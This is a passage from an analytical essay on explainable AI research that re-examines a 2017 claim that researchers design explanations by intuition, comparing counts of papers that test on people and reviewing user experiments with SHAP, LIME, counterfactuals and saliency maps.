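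*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) was one of the papers that did score 1, on much less evidence. It describes a system that names the bird in a photograph and writes a sentence justifying its answer, such as that the bird is a Kentucky warbler because it is yellow with a black cheek patch. Most of the evaluation used proxy measures, which compared the wording of these sentences with descriptions that people had written. For the human part, two experienced bird watchers looked at 91 images and ranked the sentences from five versions of the system. The full system did best, with an average rank of 2.78, but this was only a slight preference, since random ranking would give each version an average of 3.

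Choosing bird watchers was sensible, because a layperson can't tell whether a black cheek patch distinguishes a Kentucky warbler from its relatives. But in the scan, this test scored the same 1 as an experiment with 77 participants. Suh and colleagues make the same general point, that a paper can include an evaluation that isn't a good one.

### How much 17 papers can show

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the 17 papers were a random sample of XAI research in 2017. Five of 17 is 29 per cent, and a standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

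(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of papers, *p* is the share that drew on social science, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. If someone drew many random samples and computed the interval for each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true share.

| Count | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drew on social science, 5 of 17 | 29% | 13 to 53% |
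| Tested on people, 4 of 14 | 29% | 12 to 55% |
| Tested on people, with Zhang and colleagues rescored, 5 of 14 | 36% | 16 to 61% |

So even a random sample of this size could not distinguish a field in which one paper in eight tested on people from one in which half did. It would still be fairly good evidence that drawing on social science was not the norm.

The real uncertainty is larger, because the list was not a random sample. People sent in papers they knew about, and may well have sent their own. People who suggest reading for a workshop on explanation probably care more about explanation than the average machine learning researcher does, so the list may make the field look better than it was. On the other hand, the organisers' contacts may have missed whole communities, such as researchers in human-computer interaction who routinely run experiments with users. Nobody can work out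 the size of either bias from the list alone.

The papers are also not independent of one another. The five that drew on social science come from only three groups of authors. Two are by overlapping teams working on robot planning, two share a pair of authors who work on case-based reasoning, and the fifth is the position paper by Doshi-Velez and Kim. If each group counts once, three groups out of 15, or 20 per cent, drew on social science. One more or one fewer team with an interest in psychology would have noticeably changed the headline figure.

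Miller and colleagues knew that the sample was small, but wrote that the results reflected many other papers they had read and that it was "clear from our readings that the observation holds more generally". That may be true, as the three were well placed to judge, but the general claim then rests on their impression of the literature, and the count only illustrates it. They also scored the papers themselves, knowing what they hoped to find, and report no check by anyone else.

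### What the scores leave out

LIME scored 0 for social science and 1 for testing, but its inventors had thought about users more than the 0 suggests. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) cite studies of trust in automated systems and state that whether an explanation is interpretable depends on its audience. Machine learning practitioners may be able to read a small Bayesian network, a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another, while laypeople may be more comfortable with a few weighted features. The paper also criticises earlier methods for ignoring the limits of what people can take in, and it reports experiments with crowd workers and graduate students.

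*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015) received the same pair of scores, and its 0 is even less informative. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues built a program that looked like an email client and sorted messages into folders about hockey and baseball. For each message, it showed the words that had led to its guess, and users could correct it by adding words, deleting them or changing their importance.

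The 77 participants had taken at most an introductory programming course. Forty used this version, and the other 37 used one without explanations, which they could correct only by refiling messages. After half an hour, the people who had seen explanations scored 52 per cent higher on a test of how the program made its decisions, and each of their corrections improved it up to twice as much. (People without explanations could still train a more accurate sorter if it was allowed to use every word, but they labelled almost four times as many messages.)

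This is close to what Miller and colleagues wanted from the field, since researchers designed explanations for ordinary users and tested the explanations on them. Kulesza and colleagues also drew on cognitive science, citing the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird on mental models, the internal pictures people use to predict how something will behave, and a study of how people think their home heating works. But the cited research is about how people understand things, and only research on how people explain things counted under the rule.

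The findings of Kulesza and colleagues also complicate social science's advice to select only a few causes. They recommended making explanations as complete as possible without overwhelming the user, because in an earlier experiment the people given the most complete explanations understood the system best. A team that followed the social science advice without running its own experiment could have left out causes that its users needed.

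A paper could also score 0 on both counts even if its author cared about users. One that did was a paper on robots that explain themselves by Raymond Sheh, the workshop's opening speaker. Another was a 2014 paper on explaining document classifications by David Martens and Foster Provost. Martens was later the lead author of the 2025 article that revived the inmates phrase to criticize the field.

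Most importantly, Miller and colleagues did not record who each paper's intended users were, or whether the people who tested a method resembled them. The scan therefore bears on whether researchers used their own intuition to decide what makes a good explanation, but it provides no evidence about the audience they had in mind.

### How later authors reported it

Later authors have described the scan's results as bleaker than they were. In their introduction, Suh and colleagues say that it covered 23 papers "published at" the 2017 workshop and that none of them included any empirical testing. Both statements are wrong. The papers were on a reading list that was online by May, and IJCAI (2017) scheduled its workshops for 19 to 21 August. Miller and colleagues gave five of the papers a 1 for testing, and four of those five were on topic. Suh and colleagues also repeat the line about four papers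 citing social science, which contains a miscount.

They used the scan with some care otherwise, applying its rule for testing on people to a far larger count of their own. The error likely came from the 2017 text itself, which says, right after the table of results, that "serious human behavioural experiments are not currently being undertaken". Read literally, that sentence means that nobody had tested anything, but a few lines later Miller and colleagues praise LIME's inventors for their experiments and call such experiments "rare".

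Mittelstadt and colleagues mistakenly reported the scan's low figure for social science as zero, and Suh and colleagues then made the same mistake with its low figure for testing. Miller was more careful in his review, writing that the scan showed "in a small sample" that XAI research typically does not cite or build on social science. He did not mention the scan's figures on testing.

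## Larger counts of what papers cite and whether they test on people

The 2017 scan covered only 17 papers. Several groups have since collected larger samples, either to map what XAI researchers cite or to count how often they test on people. The citation maps mostly agree with the scan. In every count of testing, most papers had no participants, but the share that did ranged from 0.7 to 31 per cent.

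### Maps of what researchers cite

Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018) made a large early map of research on explanation in *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*. They started with 104 papers they already knew and added 261 by searching Scopus, a database of academic publications, for keywords such as "interpretable" and "black box". Removing irrelevant papers, such as those on how students explain things to themselves, left a core of 289. They then used Google Scholar to find the 12,412 papers that cited this core.

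A layout program mapped the core papers from these data, placing two close together if many later papers had cited both. Interpretable machine learning sat apart from cognitive psychology. Researchers who cited methods like LIME, for example, did not tend to cite Lombrozo's experiments on explanation as well. Abdul and colleagues concluded that the field "does not appear to be strongly informed by Cognitive Psychology". Interpretable machine learning also had little connection to the older work on explaining expert systems.

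This fits Miller's complaint that XAI researchers were ignorant of the social sciences. But interaction design, the profession that Cooper wanted to put in charge of software, was also far from cognitive psychology on the map. Abdul and colleagues found this curious, and suggested that designers might have gaps in their knowledge or find the theories hard to apply. Interaction designers do pay attention to users, and the same map links their work closely to user studies, so a community can read little psychology and still consider the people it builds for.

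The picture also shows only which works people cite together, not how many papers cite any psychology. It came out in April 2018, too early to show much effect from Miller's review.

A later collection gives a more favorable picture of the field. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) gathered 5,199 XAI papers that had appeared by the end of 2022 and used the academic search engine Semantic Scholar to label each with a field of study. The share of papers with authors from two or more fields was growing. Computer scientists writing about XAI also cited psychology papers on XAI more often than those papers cited them, which would be surprising if they ignored psychology.

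The labels are unreliable, though. The ten "psychology" papers that these computer scientists cited most include two technical papers on attribution methods for neural networks. The comparison also shows only which field cites the other more, and a field could come out ahead even if most of its papers cited no psychology.

In Jacovi's lists of frequently cited works, Miller's review is among the ten computer science papers that XAI researchers in computer science cited most, with 0.4 per cent of those citations compared with 1.4 per cent for LIME. The case for using social science was therefore well known by 2022. Among works of philosophy, the joint third most cited was *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, the 1948 paper by Hempel and Oppenheim that Miller and colleagues had warned XAI researchers against. Some people may have cited it to reject it, and the count includes those citations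 too.

*Multiplex coupling* (Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano, 2026), the newest map, covers 3,488 journal articles from 2017 to 2025 with a term for XAI in the title. It groups the articles once by shared references and again by keywords. The largest of the 22 reference groups, with 475 articles, draws on surveys, conceptual papers and social science about explanation. The technical groups spread into applications. For example, articles that share references on Grad-CAM, a method for drawing saliency maps, range from brain tumours to plant diseases. The largest group has only one link that remains when the analysis settings change, and it leads to articles about explainability itself.

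This suggests that social science has entered the discussion of what explanations should be like but has had little influence on the papers that apply them. I wouldn't rely on this heavily, because the groups are fragile.

When Aria and his colleagues merged the different spellings of each cited work, the groups changed almost completely. The old and new groupings scored 0.09 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no more alike than expected by chance. An article in a technical group may also cite Miller without that affecting its place on the map.

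None of these maps repeats the 2017 scan's count of papers that draw on social science, though Suh and colleagues intend to.

### Participants without psychology

In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) examined whether researchers who run experiments on people know the literature on people. They searched five years of papers from nine conferences in AI and human-computer interaction for a term such as "explainable" together with one such as "user study" or "participant", and ended up with 97 papers that had tested explanations on people.

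Rong and colleagues then analysed what the 97 papers cited. LIME, SHAP and the EU's data protection law were cited often, but only a few of the cited works were about cognition. They concluded that user studies in XAI "incorporate hardly any insights from cognitive or social sciences". There was a hint of the same pattern in the 2017 scan, where all four on-topic papers that scored 1 for testing scored 0 for drawing on social science.

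This strongly supports the 2018 wording of the charge, because it holds even for the researchers who made the most effort to consider users. It supports the 2017 wording much less, since these teams had participants and did not rely on intuition alone.

### How many papers test on people

Authors who write about this question often start from a figure of 5 per cent, from a 2018 survey by Adadi and Berrada. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the share of papers that evaluated interpretability at all, but cites it in a passage on the neglect of users, where a reader could easily take it for the share of papers with participants. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) describes the figure in much the same way. It also cites a survey by Nunes and Jannach of 190 studies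 from 1990 to 2017, of which only 21 per cent contained any evaluation beyond toy examples.

Nauta and colleagues searched twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for papers with words like "explain" or "interpret" in the title, and kept the 312 that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 33 per cent offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable, and 22 per cent included a user study. Most of the rest used proxy measures.

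None of the twelve conferences specialises in human-computer interaction, so the count covers papers by the researchers Miller and colleagues were accusing. It broadly confirms the scan's figure of four papers in 14. The true share may be a little higher than 22 per cent, because the reviewers did not look in appendices, where some teams put their user studies.

Evaluation became more rigorous between 2016 and 2020, as the share of papers with only anecdotes fell and the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly. But the share with user studies stayed at around 20 per cent. These figures show no sign that the charge had changed researchers' behaviour by 2020, although three years is not long for a field to change its habits.

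The papers with only anecdotes come closest to what Miller meant by relying on intuition, and Nauta and colleagues borrow his phrase to describe them. These papers make up a third of the literature, which is a large share but not the majority that "most of us" implies.

Keane and colleagues looked only at counterfactual explanations, such as telling a loan applicant that a smaller debt would have got her the loan. Of the 117 papers they surveyed, 36 (31 per cent) had user studies. Many of those studies compared counterfactuals with no explanation at all. That comparison can show whether counterfactuals help people, but not whether one algorithm finds better counterfactuals than another, which researchers proposing new algorithms needed to know.

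The survey covered 100 distinct methods. It gives two inconsistent figures for how many of them researchers had tested directly on people, 21 per cent in one place and 25 papers in another. User studies compared a method with a rival in only seven cases. The share of papers with user studies was also falling, because new methods were appearing faster than studies of them.

This is relevant to the most important concession in the 2017 paper, that an untested method is acceptable if somebody tests it "eventually". Most of these methods were only a few years old in 2021, so there was still time to test them. But a bank choosing among them would have had almost no evidence about which one its applicants would find most useful.

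### Why one count finds 22 per cent and another 0.7

The lowest figure comes from Suh and colleagues, who reported that only 128 of 18,254 XAI papers, or 0.7 per cent, had tested their explanations on people. If this figure and the 22 per cent measured the same thing, they would differ by a factor of about thirty.

The counts measure different things. Suh and colleagues first searched Scopus for titles and abstracts containing "XAI" or a phrase like "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning", and found 18,254 papers. They then kept only the papers whose title or abstract also had a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". They read the remaining 253 papers and found that 128 had a human evaluation, 109 had none and 16 were off topic.

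They never read the other 18,001 papers but counted them all as untested. The filter's list of accepted words does not include "study", so an abstract that reported "a user study with 40 loan officers" would have failed unless another phrase in it matched. The true share is therefore at least 0.7 per cent, and probably much higher.

Other searches confirm this. Rong and colleagues, who did include "user study" among their search terms, found 97 papers in just nine conferences over five years. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 82 user studies in healthcare alone, even after excluding, for example, studies with a simulated AI and studies whose participants lacked the relevant knowledge.

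Their screening also allows a rough estimate of the number of user studies in the whole field. Before narrowing their search to healthcare, they had 1,346 papers whose titles and abstracts suggested a user study. Of these, 274 were about healthcare, and 82 of those (30 per cent) passed the full check. They excluded another 967 for being about other subjects. If those had passed at the same rate, there would be about 370 user studies in total, which is nearly three times as many as Suh and colleagues found but still only 2 per cent of 18,254.

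The rest of the gap comes mostly from what each group counted as an XAI paper. Nauta and colleagues included only papers that introduced an explanation method, whereas Suh and colleagues included nearly everything that mentioned XAI, apart from reviews and workshop papers. Many papers that mention XAI apply an existing method to a problem in another field. The map by Aria and colleagues has clusters on remote sensing, solar power and the strength of concrete. An engineer who uses SHAP to see which ingredients make concrete stronger isn't proposing a new explanation method, and it is hard to see why she should test SHAP on people first. Suh and colleagues accept that papers using explanations for scientific discovery may not need human tests, but they assume there are few such papers, and the map suggests there may be quite a lot.

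How often papers test on people also varies by venue. *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026), a paper on research ethics in data visualisation, cites estimates that about 90 per cent of papers at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, include a study or evaluation. In its own count, 74 per cent of papers at a leading visualisation conference in 2024 and 2025 involved human participants. These figures cover all topics, not just XAI, but they suggest that any average for XAI will depend heavily on how many of the papers counted come from such conferences.

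| Count | What it covers | Years | Share tested on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a method | 2014–2020 | 22% |
| Keane and colleagues, all papers | 117 papers on counterfactuals | Mostly 2016–2021 | 31% |
| Keane and colleagues, methods only | 100 counterfactual methods | Mostly 2016–2021 | 21% or 25% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers mentioning XAI | About a decade | At least 0.7% |

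Between a fifth and a third seems a fair estimate of the share of papers proposing a new explanation method that test it on people. A smaller review of XAI for reinforcement learning, cited by Suh and colleagues, is consistent with this: 17 of its 25 papers had no user testing, so up to eight did. The share is surely lower among all papers labelled XAI. These counts don't give a precise figure for it, but in each of them most papers have no participants.

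Some of the tests that do exist are poor. Of the 128 papers that passed Suh and colleagues' check, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Some teams asked participants whether an explanation was explainable, yes or no. Others compared their method with an alternative that was obviously worse, such as one with grammatical errors.

It is also often unclear who the participants were. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 user studies and found that only 34 reported what the participants knew about AI. This is a serious gap for the charge, because a researcher who tests a heatmap on graduate students in her department has tested it on people, but they may well be people like her.

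### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim, whose work Miller and colleagues cited with approval, had proposed a way to sort such tests. It has three levels, which Nauta and colleagues use in their review:

- In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanations in a real task. The bank's own loan officers might decide on real applications, some with the table of risk points and some without.
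- In human-grounded evaluation, laypeople do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Volunteers online might read the table and guess whether the model would approve the applicant.
- In functionally grounded evaluation, nobody takes part, and researchers compute a proxy measure. They might count the inputs in the table, or delete the one with the largest effect and see how far the model's output moves.

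Each level takes fewer resources than the one before and is further from actual use. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered proxy measures appropriate in some cases, such as when a method is immature or when testing it on people would be unethical. But they thought these measures worked best after user studies had shown that people could understand that general kind of explanation.

Researchers have mostly not followed this order. In the count by Nauta and colleagues, 23 per cent of the user studies involved domain experts, or about 16 of the 312 papers (5 per cent). Researchers have put great effort into proxy measures, the level that takes the fewest resources. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) found 362 publications that introduced or used such measures, and sorted the measures into 41 groups.

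### Are people good judges of explanations?

The main objection to testing on people more is that they favour explanations that are simple and match what they already expected, whether or not those explanations are accurate. Suppose the bank's model relies heavily on the applicant's postcode. Participants asked which explanation is better may well choose a less accurate one that gives most of the weight to debt and missed payments, because it looks more sensible than an accurate one that puts the postcode at the top. If researchers relied on these ratings, the field would gradually select for explanations that are reassuring but false.

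An onlooker also cannot tell a faulty explanation from a faulty model. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate this with heatmaps. If a model labels a photograph "dog" and the heatmap is red over the grass, the model may really have relied on the grass, and the heatmap correctly shows that the model is bad. Or the model may have relied on the dog, and the heatmap is wrong. A heatmap that is red over the dog has the same problem, because a faulty method could produce it for a model that looks only at grass.

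This has happened with real methods. Nauta and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and others showing that some saliency maps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using the model at all. A viewer who sees the outline of a dog may take it as evidence that the model recognised the dog. Researchers can catch this problem without participants by scrambling the numbers inside the model and drawing the map again. If the map barely changes, it cannot have been describing what the model had learned. A map that passes this check may still be inaccurate.

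Critics also have practical objections to user studies. They say that online platforms pay their workers badly and that other teams can rarely replicate the results. A small change in a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than researchers could show to participants. An early user study may also lead researchers to abandon a good idea before they have developed it.

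These are good reasons to check accuracy without people, but much weaker reasons to leave people out altogether. The worry about comforting falsehoods applies mainly when researchers ask participants for their opinions. If participants have to predict what the model will do with new applicants, an explanation that hides the role of the postcode will lead them to wrong answers, and the explanation will score poorly. Rong and colleagues note that how well people think they understand a model often doesn't match how well they do on such tasks, which is a reason to set the task and not just hand out a questionnaire.

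Accuracy is also not enough if the applicant can't read the table. Dembinsky and colleagues write about evaluation without participants, but they still call human evaluation the gold standard for finding out whether explanations help people.

Some popular proxy measures have the same fault as the opinion surveys, because they reward explanations for being what somebody expected, even though they involve no users. In the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, one of the two properties that researchers measured most often was coherence, the degree to which an explanation agrees with existing knowledge and beliefs. A researcher might measure it by comparing a heatmap with the region that an expert would have marked.

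Suh and colleagues reply to the practical complaints by pointing out that researchers use the standard datasets for testing AI systems even though those are also biased, unrepresentative and slow to collect. They add that no drug company would sell a medicine without clinical trials, however well it had worked in mice. The comparison is fair for explanations that people will rely on, but it also supports the other side, because nobody faults a pharmacologist for publishing a study of mice. Drug companies have to run trials before they sell a drug, but a paper on a new explanation method may be many steps away from use in a bank.

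### Psychology in place of testing

The literature on counterfactuals shows what can happen when researchers follow only half of Miller's advice. Researchers who invent methods for generating counterfactuals generally claim that a good counterfactual stays close to the real case and changes few inputs. They support the claim by measuring closeness and counting changes, which shows that their methods produce the counterfactuals they wanted, but not that anyone else wants them. Keane and colleagues point out that a counterfactual house with 2.312 rooms is very close to a real house with two rooms, but is meaningless.

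The inventors did not agree on how many changes count as few, either. Some allowed one or two, and others between 8 and 30. The first direct tests on people came from a single research group, whose participants preferred two or three changes to one.

Some of the inventors' confidence came from psychology. Keane and colleagues write that Miller's review "perhaps convinced the XAI community" that counterfactuals mattered. Together with other work in psychology and philosophy, the review strengthened the belief that people would find counterfactuals natural, especially if they stayed close to the original case and made few changes. But many of these claims lacked solid evidence.

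Miller is not solely to blame for this, since he and his colleagues had also asked for experiments. Unsurprisingly, many researchers cited a review without running an experiment, because a citation takes a minute and an experiment can take months.

Citing the charge made no visible difference to whether researchers tested on people. According to Suh and colleagues, the 2017 paper gained roughly 15 citations between 2018 and 2019 and 100 between 2023 and 2024, but only 11 of the 253 papers they read cited it. Six of those tested on people and five did not, almost exactly the 54 per cent rate among all the on-topic papers they read. They complain that even papers pointing to the need for human evaluation do not carry it out, which is unfair to the six that did. With only 11 papers, the Wilson interval for the share that tested on people runs from 28 to 79 per cent, so a real effect in either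 direction could easily have gone unnoticed. And because all 253 papers already mentioned human or user evaluation in the title or abstract, the comparison cannot detect researchers who began thinking about users because of the charge.

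## Experiments on technical explanation formats with non-experts

Most XAI papers have no participants, but a format chosen by instinct and never shown to a loan applicant might still help one. The best evidence against the charge would therefore be experiments in which technical formats helped non-experts despite not being designed for them. Such results would show that researchers had done little harm by building explanations for themselves, though not that they had considered non-experts.

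Some explanation formats test the charge better than others. LIME's inventors tested it on crowd workers, and researchers have long recommended counterfactual explanations for people like the loan applicant, so it would be only mildly surprising if non-experts did well with either. Success with SHAP or saliency maps would be stronger evidence against the charge. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, write that XAI methods originally supported debugging and validation, and that managers and other decision-makers began using them later.

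### One refusal, several formats

A smaller model than the one in the earlier loan example makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose a bank scores applicants with this formula and approves anyone above 0:

score = −1 + 0.05 × income in thousands of dollars − 0.8 × missed payments

The average applicant earns $40,000 and has missed 0.5 payments, and so scores −1 + 2 − 0.4 = 0.6. A man who earns $30,000 and has missed two payments scores −1 + 1.5 − 1.6 = −1.1, and the bank turns him down.

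SHAP divides the gap of 1.7 between those two scores among the inputs. The analyst starts from the average applicant and swaps in the man's details one at a time. Changing the income takes the score from 0.6 to 0.1, and changing the missed payments then takes it to −1.1. So income gets −0.5 and missed payments get −1.2. The numbers are the same in the opposite order because this model adds up its inputs.

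Order matters once inputs interact. Suppose the bank takes off a further 0.4 from anyone who earns under $35,000 and has missed more than one payment, so that the man scores −1.5. Changing his income first gives −0.5 for income and −1.6 for missed payments. Changing his missed payments first gives −0.9 and −1.2. SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives −0.7 and −1.4, so each input takes half of the extra penalty. For any number of inputs *n*, the attribution of input *i* is its Shapley value:

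φᵢ = Σ over *S* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is a set of other inputs the analyst has already swapped in, and *v*(*S*) is the score at that point. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before *i*. With 20 inputs there are more than two quintillion orders, so SHAP software uses shortcuts and sampling.

LIME does not use the average applicant as a starting point. Its search for a weighted sum *g* that imitates the bank's model *f* near this man looks like this as a formula:

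min over *g*:  Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

Each *z* is an altered copy of his application. The weight π(*z*) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(*g*) penalizes using many inputs. Since the bank's formula is already a weighted sum, LIME would roughly recover it, with +0.05 for each thousand dollars of income and −0.8 for each missed payment. Income has a positive number in LIME because a higher income would help him, and a negative one in SHAP because his actual income is lower than average. Both are correct.

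A saliency map can work like LIME's slopes, giving each pixel a number for how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method for image classifiers, in which the software works backwards through the network from the output, then enlarges the resulting coarse map to fit the picture. The viewer can see where the model was sensitive, but not what about that region mattered.

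A counterfactual explanation for the man could be that if he had missed no payments, he would have scored 0.5 and got the loan. But an income above $52,000 would also have been enough, and so would one missed payment with an income above $36,000. Which of these the software returns depends on how its designer weighs a thousand dollars against a missed payment.

### What the reader has to know already

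The man cannot do much with "income −0.5, missed payments −1.2" unless he also knows the following:

- The baseline. The numbers compare him with the average applicant. Compared with a borrower who earns $50,000 and has never missed a payment, they would be −1.0 and −1.6. Compared with people who earn $25,000, his income would count in his favour.
- The scale. The numbers are in points of score, which mean nothing to him until he learns that the bank approves people above 0. Cancelling the −1.2 would lift him to 0.1, just enough for the loan. Cancelling the −0.5 would leave him at −0.6.
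- How the inputs are encoded. He needs to know that income is in thousands and over what period the bank counts missed payments. He also needs to know that a minus sign describes an effect on the score and is not advice. Both of his numbers are negative, but he needs his income to go up and his missed payments to go down.

The counterfactual is easier to use, but the applicant should know that it describes only one of several routes to approval. He should also know that he can't undo a missed payment and can only wait for it to drop off his record.

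### Reading more into a chart than it contains

People do make the mistake about the minus sign, or something very like it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) give the example of a user who correctly sees which inputs mattered most but wrongly infers that an input with a negative contribution should be increased. They studied such errors in a setting close to the loan example. They recast a standard set of credit applications as requests for a higher credit card limit, and trained a small neural network on six of the 23 inputs, which was right 73 per cent of the time.

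Nine people then looked at a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot for an applicant. An ICE plot is a curve that shows how the output for one person would change if one input varied and the rest stayed the same. The interviewers asked the participants for information that was in the explanations and for information that was not.

The participants generally read correctly what an explanation showed. When they wanted information it did not show, they often made up a plausible answer without realizing it. For example, they treated properties of the ICE curves as evidence of how important an input was. In the loan example this would be a mistake, because every applicant has the same income curve, rising by 0.05 per thousand dollars, but the attribution to income is zero for someone who earns exactly $40,000.

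Xuan and colleagues found that offering more explanations did not reliably correct the mistakes, whether through a dashboard or a chatbot that chose an explanation to suit each question. They then built a chatbot that tells people why the explanation they are viewing cannot answer their question before supplying one that can. In an online experiment with 316 participants, this made people significantly better at recognising conclusions that an explanation did not support.

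These results are kinder to the formats than the charge would lead one to expect, since laypeople could read what was on the page. But nine people is a small group, and the researchers had made the task easier by cutting the inputs to six and using established chart designs. The errors are also of a kind that a designer could easily overlook, because someone who knows how an ICE plot works would not think of using it to rank inputs. (Knowledge of machine learning is no guarantee either, as Xuan and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists widely misused interpretability tools.)

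Professional expertise in another field does not always help people understand technical explanations. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study of what the EU's data protection law requires of explanations, participants variously called a SHAP plot "somewhat useful", "uninformative" and "too difficult for me". Two thought it might be misleading, though another said it allowed people to understand the model. Participants also thought that customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation, and that the plot could show them where to inquire further. Showing where to inquire is a more modest use than helping people understand the model, but it could be valuable to someone the bank has refused.

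### Whether people can predict the model

Asking people to predict what the model will do next is a stricter test than asking for their opinions. Anyone who understands the −0.8 in the bank's formula should be able to work out that the man would still be refused with one missed payment.

The best-known experiments of this kind date from soon after the charge. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues recruited 1,250 people online to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Most participants had help from a model, which was a weighted sum like the bank's. The researchers varied whether these participants saw the weights or only the predictions, and whether the model used two inputs or eight. All versions gave the same predictions on ordinary apartments, so differences in behaviour there had to come from how the researchers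 presented the model.

People who saw the two weights were best at predicting what the model would predict. People who saw all eight were worst, behind even those who saw no weights. (The researchers had not planned the comparison for the eight-weight group in advance, but it came out the same way in a second experiment with 750 people.)

Being able to predict the model did not help people use it. Those who saw the simple formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than those who had the eight-input black box, although following them would have improved their estimates. They were also worse at catching a mistake. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it badly overpriced an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights could in principle have spotted the problem, but they stayed closer to the bad prediction than participants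 who couldn't see them.

Information overload seems the most likely reason that people who saw the model's weights were worse at correcting its mistakes. When another 1,000 people made their own estimates before seeing the model, those shown the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In a final experiment, a note pointing out the unusual apartments nearly eliminated the disadvantage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that designers should test on users rather than rely on intuition, which those who make the charge also recommend.

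These participants saw the exact weights of a simple model, not the output of SHAP or LIME. Exact weights are about the best that LIME could give them, and eight were already too many. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) found something similar with 1,000 participants. People became less accurate at predicting a model's output, or the effect of a small change to its input, as the number of arithmetic operations increased. The bank's formula takes four operations, and a similar one using all 23 inputs in the credit data would take 46.

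Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested standard explanation formats. According to a review by Rong and colleagues, LIME on tabular data was the only method that improved people's objective understanding. LIME on text had no measurable effect, and neither did prototypes, which are typical examples of a class.

The results of the other experiments in the review vary. Wang and Yin found that both feature importance and counterfactuals improved tested understanding, and Alqaraawi and others found the same for saliency maps. But Bell and others found that people predicted a black box with no explanation better than a transparent model with SHAP values. Sixt and others found that none of the techniques they examined beat showing people example images from each class. Rong and colleagues report that explanations had mixed effects on tested understanding but fairly consistently made people feel that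 they understood.

### Feeling informed

That difference matters because many researchers only ask people whether they feel they understand. Truss and colleagues did so in August 2026 with 128 people recruited online. Each person looked at seven charts of models' behaviour, including SHAP and LIME plots and a saliency map, and rated the statement "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5. Everyone saw the charts both alone and with a written explanation from a language model.

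People rated how well they felt they understood the charts at 3.61 on average for the charts alone and 3.96 with the text. Their trust in the prediction also rose, from 3.76 to 4.01. They felt they understood the SHAP beeswarm plot least, which shows the attributions for a whole dataset as coloured dots. It averaged 3.32, even with the ratings for the version with text included.

The score of 3.61 for technical charts with no help is weak evidence against the charge, because participants never had to show that they had understood anything. Also, 59 per cent of them claimed to use XAI tools at least weekly, so either many were not laypeople or many had misunderstood the question. Only 75 of the 128 passed all the checks on attention and honesty, although the gains were about the same among those who did.

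The texts may also have worked partly as advertising. One, which accompanied a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, mentioned that such heatmaps had made factory inspectors more accurate. That gives readers a reason to trust the model whether or not they can interpret the heatmap. Felt understanding also rose most for this heatmap, by 0.53 points.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared participants' feelings with their performance. It used placebic explanations, which sound like explanations but contain no new information. The idea comes from 1970s experiments in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues found that people would accept an empty excuse for a small inconvenience. In the 2025 study, 189 Americans had to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension.

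The participants practised on ten cases and then took a test on ten more without help. During practice, a third of them saw only the correct answers. Another third also saw placebic explanations, for example that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. The rest saw what the researchers called actionable explanations, for example that this person will live long and should therefore file later to get larger monthly payments.

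| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.52 |

People given actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors than people given placebic ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent. Someone judging by satisfaction alone would have thought the empty explanations were just as good.

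The study is less decisive than its abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the actionable group significantly outperformed both others, but its advantage in error over people given no explanation was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). The advantage was significant only for the bonus payments, which depended on the same answers. Two of the three satisfaction statements were about enjoying the agent, so it is unsurprising that the ratings did not track learning. Ratings of whether the explanations had helped people understand did rise as errors fell (a correlation of −0.32). The experiment shows that satisfaction surveys can be badly misleading, but it isn't evidence about SHAP or LIME, because the researchers wrote all the explanations themselves.

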